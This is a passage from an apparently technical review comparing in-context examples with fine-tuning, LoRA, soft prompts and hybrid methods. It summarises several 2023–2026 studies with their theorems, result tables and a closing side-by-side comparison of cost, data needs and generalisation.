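A short prompt such as "Answer in French" can determine the language of a very long reply, which seems to conflict with the result on short prompts. The difference arises because Yu and colleagues measure error by giving the model the correct answer so far at each step. After one French sentence, the model would continue in French even without the instruction, so the instruction affects only the first few tokens and has little effect on the average error. Those few tokens can still determine everything that follows, as they did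 in the comparisons of base and post-trained models.

The result on long prompts may limit many-shot prompting, but the length at which the problem must appear depends on the model, and the theorem doesn't give that length for any real one. Models such as Gemini 1.5 Pro got better at a new task when given more examples, so they evidently hadn't reached it.

Yu and colleagues also ask how much data it takes to trust a prompt found by search. Let L be the maximum prompt length, T the vocabulary size and N the number of test questions. With probability 1 − δ, the success rate on those questions differs from the true rate by at most

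[√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))] / √N

For a prompt of up to 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a 5% risk of error, keeping this difference below 10 percentage points takes about 945,000 questions, more than almost any developer has. The bound requires so many because it covers every possible prompt at once, including one that happens to suit the test questions. If the developer fixes the prompt before looking at the questions, a standard statistical bound requires fewer than 200.

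### How much a context or a fine-tune can hold

A model can receive new data in its context or through training, and both have limited capacity. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measure the benefit in bits. If the data raise the probability of the right answer from one eighth to one half, for example, the model gains two bits. They prove that for either method,

average gain = information stored about the answer + prior repair − decoding loss

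Prior repair is the benefit of correcting the model's general expectations, such as which answers are permitted. Decoding loss is the part of this potential benefit that the model fails to turn into better predictions. A context can provide prior repair even if it contains no information about the particular question, which is how Chlon and Huang explain why examples with random labels help.

The size of the window limits how much information a context can provide, and a fine-tune can store at most the number of trained parameters times the bits in each. At 16 bits per parameter, rank-8 LoRA on one matrix could hold about a million bits, while 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 contain at most about 17,000. Storage is therefore unlikely to limit LoRA when a developer has only a few examples. These are upper limits, though, and training may use only a small part of that capacity.

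Chlon and Huang tested the ceilings on a transformer with 104,194 parameters that solves regression problems from examples in its context. When all the examples fitted in the window, prompting beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per query, and every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the model worse. When the window held only eight examples, prompting could not use any more, and full fine-tuning overtook it at 128 examples. With 1,024 examples, fine-tuning gained 10.7 of a possible 11.5 bits. In 25 of 64 comparisons, the ceilings and the measured gain of one method were enough to predict which method would do better, and all 25 predictions were correct.

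The equation holds for any model, but the ceilings are harder to use with the largest ones. Calculating them exactly requires knowing how much information the data contain about future questions, which researchers can know for regression problems they designed but not for ordinary text. Chlon and Huang therefore also provide a statistical test that compares the two methods on new questions.

They also applied some of these tools to GPT-2. When four passages fit in its context window, fine-tuning on them still beat putting them in the prompt by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. The prompt contained all the information in the passages, so the prompted model must have missed at least that much of the possible gain.

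## Direct comparisons of examples and weight updates

A developer with a few dozen examples has to decide whether to put them in the prompt or train on them. The theorems about soft prompts and adapters don't settle this, and apart from the tests of URIAL, most of the experiments so far test only one method. A fair comparison uses the same model, data and test questions for both methods.

Early comparisons of few-shot prompting and fine-tuning often used different models. Brown and colleagues, for example, compared few-shot GPT-3 with a fine-tuned BERT-Large, though GPT-3 had about 500 times as many weights. Many researchers believed that fine-tuned models coped worse with unfamiliar data, partly because they picked up misleading correlations. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods using the same models and the same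 number of examples, at sizes from 125 million to 30 billion weights, and found that they generalised about equally well. Results varied a lot with model size and the number of examples, so the supposed weakness of fine-tuning came at least partly from unequal set-ups.

A fair comparison needs more than the same model. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* that some studies that found prompting better had fine-tuned for only one pass over the data, while others that found fine-tuning better had given the two methods different numbers of examples. They also object to comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct text under each method. Fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the input, so a higher probability under one method doesn't prove that the model has learned the task better.

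### Four examples against a trained adapter

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, compared examples with trained adapters in 18 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights. They used nine behaviours of three kinds:

- **Traits:** answering in French, in bullet points, as a pirate or as a grumpy critic.
- **Transformations:** copying the input, returning its last word, or repeating it only if a condition holds.
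- **Arbitrary mappings:** replacing the first letter of the input according to a fixed cipher, or answering with the word that a made-up table assigns to that letter. A model can't know these rules from pretraining.

They adapted each model with four examples in the prompt, with a rank-8 LoRA, and with what they call a shift adapter. The shift adapter adds one trained vector per layer to the hidden state at every position, and the vector is the same for every input. The table shows the average gain over the unadapted model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect score:

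| Behaviours | Four examples | LoRA | Constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Transformations | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Arbitrary mappings | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

LoRA beat the examples in every row, but both adapters trained on 160 answers, 40 times as many as the prompt contained. The averages also combine very different results from different models. On traits, Qwen3.6 with 27 billion weights gained 0.56 from four examples and only slightly more, 0.61, from LoRA. The smallest Qwen2.5 gained nothing from the examples and 0.34 from LoRA.

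The scoring also puts the examples at a disadvantage on two traits, the pirate and the critic. Gröger and colleagues measured how many words an answer shared with the one the same model wrote when a system message told it to play the role. LoRA trained on 160 answers of that kind and could learn their wording, whereas a prompted model could sound just as much like a pirate while using different words. In four of the models, 87 to 99% of the prompted answers contained pirate vocabulary, against 98 to 100% with the constant shift, but the average gain from examples on this trait was only 0.11. Some low scores did reflect poor answers. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights refused to answer, and two larger Llama models sometimes continued the list of questions and answers instead of answering the new question.

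The 0.02 on arbitrary mappings needs the most careful interpretation. Four examples can cover only four letters, so the prompt also contained the complete 26-word table, but the models still failed to apply it. One possible reason is that models read tokens rather than letters, which makes it awkward to look something up by first letter, and 160 training answers provide practice at this kind of lookup. The result shows that these models used this table badly, but it doesn't rule out that examples can teach an arbitrary mapping. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, large models learned new symbols for familiar categories from 16 examples.

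#### The part of the change that every input shares

To compare how the methods work, Gröger and colleagues measured the change in the hidden state h at each layer and split it in two:

h_adapted(x) − h_base(x) = F̄ + F̃(x)

F̄ is the average change over all inputs, and F̃(x) is the remainder for input x. Suppose an adapter changes the hidden state by (3, 1) for one input and by (3, −1) for another. The shared part F̄ is (3, 0), and the input-specific parts F̃(x) are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Each change has a squared length of 10 and the shared part has a squared length of 9, so the shared part accounts for 90% of the squared length.

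For LoRA, the shared part accounted for 83% on average across 17 standard benchmarks, such as sentiment analysis and science questions. This explains why a constant shift can do so well. On those benchmarks, the unadapted models averaged 62.0%, LoRA 74.5% and the constant shift 74.6%. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the shift has about 43,000 trained numbers, while LoRA has 9.2 million. Full fine-tuning reached 71.8%. Overfitting or the short training run of 500 steps probably explains this lower score better than any limit of the method, since full fine-tuning has far more freedom than a constant shift.

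Gröger and colleagues conclude that the base model already has the expertise and that adaptation only activates it. This is plausible for the benchmarks, because a vector that is the same for every question can't contain the answers to new ones. But the constant shift also gained 0.68 on the arbitrary mappings, which no base model could have learned beforehand. A constant vector can therefore store some new content, so its success alone doesn't prove that the model already had the rule. Gröger and colleagues accept that in this case the adapter supplies the table and the base model supplies the ability to use one.

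In their tests on early checkpoints of OLMo 2, LoRA also did more than a constant shift could. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA could make the model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while the shift could do so in no more than 8. By 105 billion tokens, the two methods were about equal.

In-context examples depend less on the shared part. Gröger and colleagues ran each model with only the shared part of the change, then with everything except the shared part, and calculated how much of the original gain survived:

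| | Examples, shared part only | LoRA, shared part only | Examples, shared part removed | LoRA, shared part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | 64% | 87% | −25% | 43% |
| Transformations | 46% | 89% | −2% | 62% |

The first two columns suggest that the effect of examples varies more from input to input, which would be expected if attention heads compare each new question with the examples. The third column is harder to interpret. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left only about 15% of the gain, so most of the loss came from subtracting any vector that large. The result is clearer on four standard tasks, including news topics and film reviews, where subtracting the shared part left 39% of the gain, compared with 80% for a random vector.

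The shared part of the examples' effect was also nearly orthogonal to LoRA's, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.04 in typical layers on traits and transformations. On the four standard tasks, however, the similarity between their total changes to the hidden states rose from zero in the first tenth of the layers to 0.74 in the last tenth. Examples and LoRA thus change the hidden states in different ways through the network but produce fairly similar states just before the answer.

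The near-zero figure may exaggerate the difference, because it compares the vector that LoRA adds at one layer with the total change that the examples have caused up to that layer. Comparing the total change from each is fairer, and these also start out unrelated.

### The same sixteen examples in the prompt and in the weights

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, came closer to using the same data for prompting and training. They either put 16 examples of a simple task in the prompt of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights or trained the model on them. The trained models then answered with no examples in the prompt. Context distillation, in the last column, trains a model to reproduce, without the examples in its prompt, the answers it gives with them.

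| Task | Examples in prompt | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Context distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 93.6% | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.0% |
| Capitals | 97.0% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Past tense | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.5% | 91.9% |
| English to French | 86.8% | 75.2% | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| Doubling a number | 80.6% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Adding seven | 83.9% | 81.7% | 67.4% | 79.2% |
| Average | 89.3% | 87.9% | 86.5% | 88.0% |

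LoRA's large advantage disappears when the amounts of data are nearly equal, even though Skianis and Likas used 30 further items to choose settings such as the learning rate for the trained methods. In-context examples did best at recalling a fact or a word, while training did much better at doubling numbers.

The result for doubling is surprising because the prompt contained every example that the trained model had seen. The small Qwen model probably had enough evidence for the rule but used it unreliably, which Chlon and Huang call decoding loss.

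The prompted and fine-tuned models gave the same answer to 81 to 83% of the test questions. After the last layer, training and the examples had changed the hidden state in similar directions (cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.82), which agrees well with the late convergence that Gröger and colleagues found.

The methods differed more when Skianis and Likas changed the wording of the prompt. The usual format was "Input:" followed by a word and "Output:". When they switched to a question-and-answer format, the model with examples still scored 89%, but a model with a trained rank-1 update to a single matrix, in effect the smallest possible LoRA, fell to 48%. The examples presumably used the new format too, so the prompted model had demonstrations of it, while the trained model had learned its task in only one format. Training on several formats might well close the gap.

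### Using a fact in a direction that training didn't show

Both methods can do well on new questions that resemble the examples. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, asked what happens when a question requires an inference that the data support but never state. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents, or put the whole set in its context. (For the largest sets they used only an eighth of the documents in the context, since long contexts confused the model and many facts appeared more than once.)

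Their clearest test used 3,600 descriptions of fictional celebrities. The data might state that Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*, always putting her name before the description. The test gives the description and asks which of four names matches it. Gemini chose the right name nearly every time when the descriptions were in its context, but almost never after fine-tuning. Random guessing would have been right about a quarter of the time, so fine-tuning had not only failed to teach the reversal but also taught the model to prefer names that came at the end of other training sentences, whatever the description.

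The advantage of the context was smaller in other tests:

- On comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the context helped noticeably but less than with the celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that nonsense words make a long context harder to use, because replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also lowered the score.
- On a connected body of facts about 110 invented categories, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Other facts in the set may have supported them indirectly. The context was still better on reversals and on two-step deductions.
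- When the data gave only a category's parent and the model had to infer everything else about it, neither method did well.

The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B was also an exception. On some tests, including the deductions, it did worse with the documents in its context than after fine-tuning.

Most of this data consisted of statements rather than worked inputs and outputs, so it supports a claim about contexts in general more than one about few-shot prompting. One preliminary experiment did use worked examples, from which the model had to learn an invented operation that resembles taking a derivative and, for instance, turns 64ˣ into x⁶⁴. Prompting scored higher than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but its score stayed flat as more were added, while fine-tuning kept improving.

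Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They asked a model to read the data in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and further conclusions, which they added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on this larger set usually worked as well as or better than putting the original documents in context. The original data already contained the information, so ordinary fine-tuning lacked a statement of it in the form the test required.

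### Learning a new grammar

The formal-language study by Ghosh and colleagues supports the opposite conclusion. They wrote artificial grammars that produce strings of digits, letters or rare tokens. In one grammar, the lowest-level rules produce short blocks such as "31", "123", "65" and "645", and higher-level rules determine how the blocks may be ordered. The strings have no meaning, so a model can't rely on what it has learned about words. The researchers gave 18 base models, with up to 13 billion weights, the same sample of strings either as training data or as a prompt, with no instructions in either case.

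They avoided the problem of comparing probabilities by testing whether each model could distinguish valid strings from copies in which one token had been changed to break the grammar. The score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen valid string gets a higher probability per token than a randomly chosen broken one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

After full fine-tuning on about 512 strings, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the average for a model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning also scored higher in most models when both methods used the same number of strings, and its lead grew as that number increased. Only a few models, such as Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did nearly as well with prompting. Prompting was also more sensitive to the choice of tokens. It did worst with tokens that were rare in the model's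 pretraining data, even though the grammar was the same.

Fine-tuning's lead disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues tested the models on altered versions of the grammar. Both methods did about equally well and handled only the version closest to the original. So fine-tuning was better at producing more examples like its training data, which is what a developer usually wants from a classifier or a fixed output format. The celebrity test required the model to use its data in a new way, and putting the data in the context worked better. But in the same study, fine-tuning generalised better than prompting on an established set of English inference questions, so this isn't a general law. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test adapters or post-trained models.

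#### Equal accuracy with different habits

In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) used the same examples in the same order for both methods. Each input was a pair of whole numbers below 100, equivalent to a point on a square grid. A straight line divided the grid into two classes with the meaningless labels "Baz" and "Rud". The researchers could test the model on all 10,000 points and see exactly where its boundary between the classes lay.

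Llama 3 8B learned this rule about equally fast and equally well by either method, with up to 200 examples per class. This result contrasts with the 0.02 that Gröger and colleagues measured on arbitrary mappings. It shows that examples can teach a made-up rule when there are enough of them and the model can handle the inputs. Several newer or larger models did worse than Llama 3 on the same examples, so the result depends on the model.

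The prompted and fine-tuned models made different mistakes. With few examples, the prompted model tended to give a point the same label as earlier points that shared one of its numbers. It also pulled the boundary towards the diagonal, as if the task were to say which number is larger. Fine-tuning produced a weaker pull towards the diagonal and more confident answers. When the two labels strictly alternated in the prompt, the prompted model ignored the numbers and gave every new point the next label in the sequence. Longer repeating patterns had little or no effect.

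Confavreux and colleagues found a matching difference inside the network. Full fine-tuning made the activations for all points with the same label nearly identical from the middle layers onward, while prompting preserved differences between individual points. LoRA was in between but closer to full fine-tuning. They suggest that discarding those differences may explain why fine-tuned models sometimes generalise less well, but the evidence so far is only correlational.

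### Hybrids that train on the examples

A developer can also train on the examples and then keep them in some form when the model answers. Test-time training does this by fitting a small LoRA for each new task. For every example, the model sees the other examples as a prompt and learns to predict the answer that was left out:

minimise Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | all examples except i, xᵢ)

After training, the prompt contains all the examples as usual. By then, the model has been trained to use these particular examples to answer this kind of question.

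In *Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2026) train the context and keep the model's weights fixed. They run the model on the examples once and save the keys and values that each attention layer computes. They then train a prefix that starts from these keys and values, whereas ordinary prefix tuning starts from vectors unrelated to the task. When they train the prefix on one example, they mask the part that came from that example so the model can't just copy the answer. They also drop some prefix positions at random during training to prevent overfitting.

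They compared the methods on the same examples, usually 10 or 16 per task. The four columns are a mixture of language tasks (with GPT-2), exam questions from MMLU (Llama 3.2 3B), difficult reasoning tasks (Llama 3 8B) and the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC (Llama 3.2 1B, after fine-tuning on 400 other puzzles):

| Method | Language tasks | Exam questions | Reasoning | Grid puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
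| No examples | 34.9% | 35.8% | 40.9% | 1.0% |
| Examples in prompt | 35.6% | 41.2% | 50.4% | 13.3% |
| Prompt tuning, 32 vectors | 41.4% | 39.2% | 50.8% | 12.0% |
| Prefix tuning, 32 positions | 42.0% | 39.9% | 52.7% | 9.3% |
| LoRA | 42.8% | 40.1% | 51.7% | 13.5% |
| Test-time training | 44.1% | 43.6% | 57.8% | 23.8% |
| Context tuning | 44.2% | 43.7% | 57.9% | 23.8% |
| Test-time training, then context tuning | 47.6% | 44.1% | 58.2% | 25.8% |

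Which plain method works best depends on the model. GPT-2 barely benefits from examples in its prompt, so any training helps it more. Llama 3.2 3B uses examples fairly well, and on exam questions, prompting with examples beat all three plain training methods. The hybrids did better than every plain method in all four columns. On the language tasks, context tuning took 145 seconds per task to train, compared with 342 for test-time training.

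Lu and colleagues credit the starting point for much of this improvement, but their ablation suggests that it isn't enough by itself. Without the mask and the random dropping, context tuning scored 41.0%, 40.2%, 51.4% and 21.0%, practically the same as an ordinary prefix of the same length (41.1%, 38.8%, 52.8% and 20.5%). In the first three columns, the mask contributed more of the gain than the random dropping. The mask prevents the model from copying the answer it is supposed to learn, as test-time training also does. On the grid puzzles, the mask lowered the score, perhaps because each puzzle has only a few examples and hiding one loses too much. Lu and colleagues therefore left it out there, and the gain came from the random dropping.

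The benefit extends to larger models. On the reasoning tasks, Qwen3 with 32 billion weights scored 63.1% with examples, 56.4% with ordinary prefix tuning and 69.1% with context tuning. Ordinary prefix tuning scored worse than examples alone in all five larger models that Lu and colleagues tried, perhaps because ten examples are too few to train a prefix from scratch.

Context distillation trains a model to imitate a prompted model, then removes the examples after training. In the experiment by Skianis and Likas, it preserved nearly all of the examples' benefit (88.0%, against 89.3% for the prompted model). On the doubling task, the distilled model outperformed the prompted model by 99.3% to 80.6%. The prompt contained the answers to the 16 training questions, so the prompted model probably gave the distilled model correct answers to learn from.

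In their main experiment, Skianis and Likas gave the small model's weights and the 16 examples to a frontier model, such as Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to edit the weights so that the small model could do the task without examples. The frontier model could run the small one at most 50 times and could not use gradient-based training. Nobody told it about function vectors, yet in 89 of 138 runs its main strategy was to measure how the examples changed the hidden state and write that change into the weights. Fable 5.1 typically changed 8,512 of the small model's 494 million weights, and the edited model averaged 88.5%.

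This is good evidence that, for simple word tasks, a small, permanent edit can reproduce much of what examples do. The comparison somewhat favors the editors, because they knew the tasks and made up further examples of their own. When Fable 5.1 could use only the 16 examples, the score was 79.5% on the one split tested. The edits were also brittle. Fable 5.1's edits scored only 13% in the question-and-answer format that had reduced the rank-1 update's score to 48%.

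### The methods side by side

When methods are about equally accurate, the choice often depends on cost. If training costs T and in-context examples add e to the cost of each query, training becomes cheaper after T/e queries. The table combines these practical differences with the experimental results and counts prefix tuning as a soft prompt. Its entries come from different models and tasks, so small differences between columns mean little.

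| | Examples in the prompt | Soft prompt | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Ends with the prompt, as van Duijn and colleagues note | Lu and colleagues reuse the trained vectors for every query | *LoRA* (2021) keeps a small set of added weights, which developers can merge into the model | Gröger and colleagues update every weight, which gives a new copy of the model |
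| Data needed | About 16 examples; Skianis and Likas gained only 0.4 points from 16 more | 10 to 16 examples gave mixed results in the tests by Lu and colleagues | 16 examples for word tasks in Skianis and Likas; Gröger and colleagues used 160 | 16 examples for word tasks in Skianis and Likas; about 512 for a new grammar in Ghosh and colleagues |
| New mappings | Almost no gain from four examples in Gröger and colleagues; level with fine-tuning at up to 200 per class in Confavreux and colleagues | Fell short on a mixture of two coins in Genewein and colleagues | A gain of 0.87 on arbitrary mappings in Gröger and colleagues | An AUC above 0.99 on a new grammar in Ghosh and colleagues |
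| Generalisation | Nearly perfect on reversed facts in Lampinen and colleagues; 89% after rewording in Skianis and Likas | Worse than plain examples on new questions in five larger models in Lu and colleagues | A rank-1 version fell to 48% after rewording in Skianis and Likas | Better than examples on the same grammar and equal on altered ones in Ghosh and colleagues |
| Cost per query | Extra computation on every query, as Ghosh and colleagues note | 32 extra positions in the shorter version tested by Lu and colleagues | Nothing extra after merging, according to *LoRA* (2021) | Nothing extra; Ghosh and colleagues place the cost in training |
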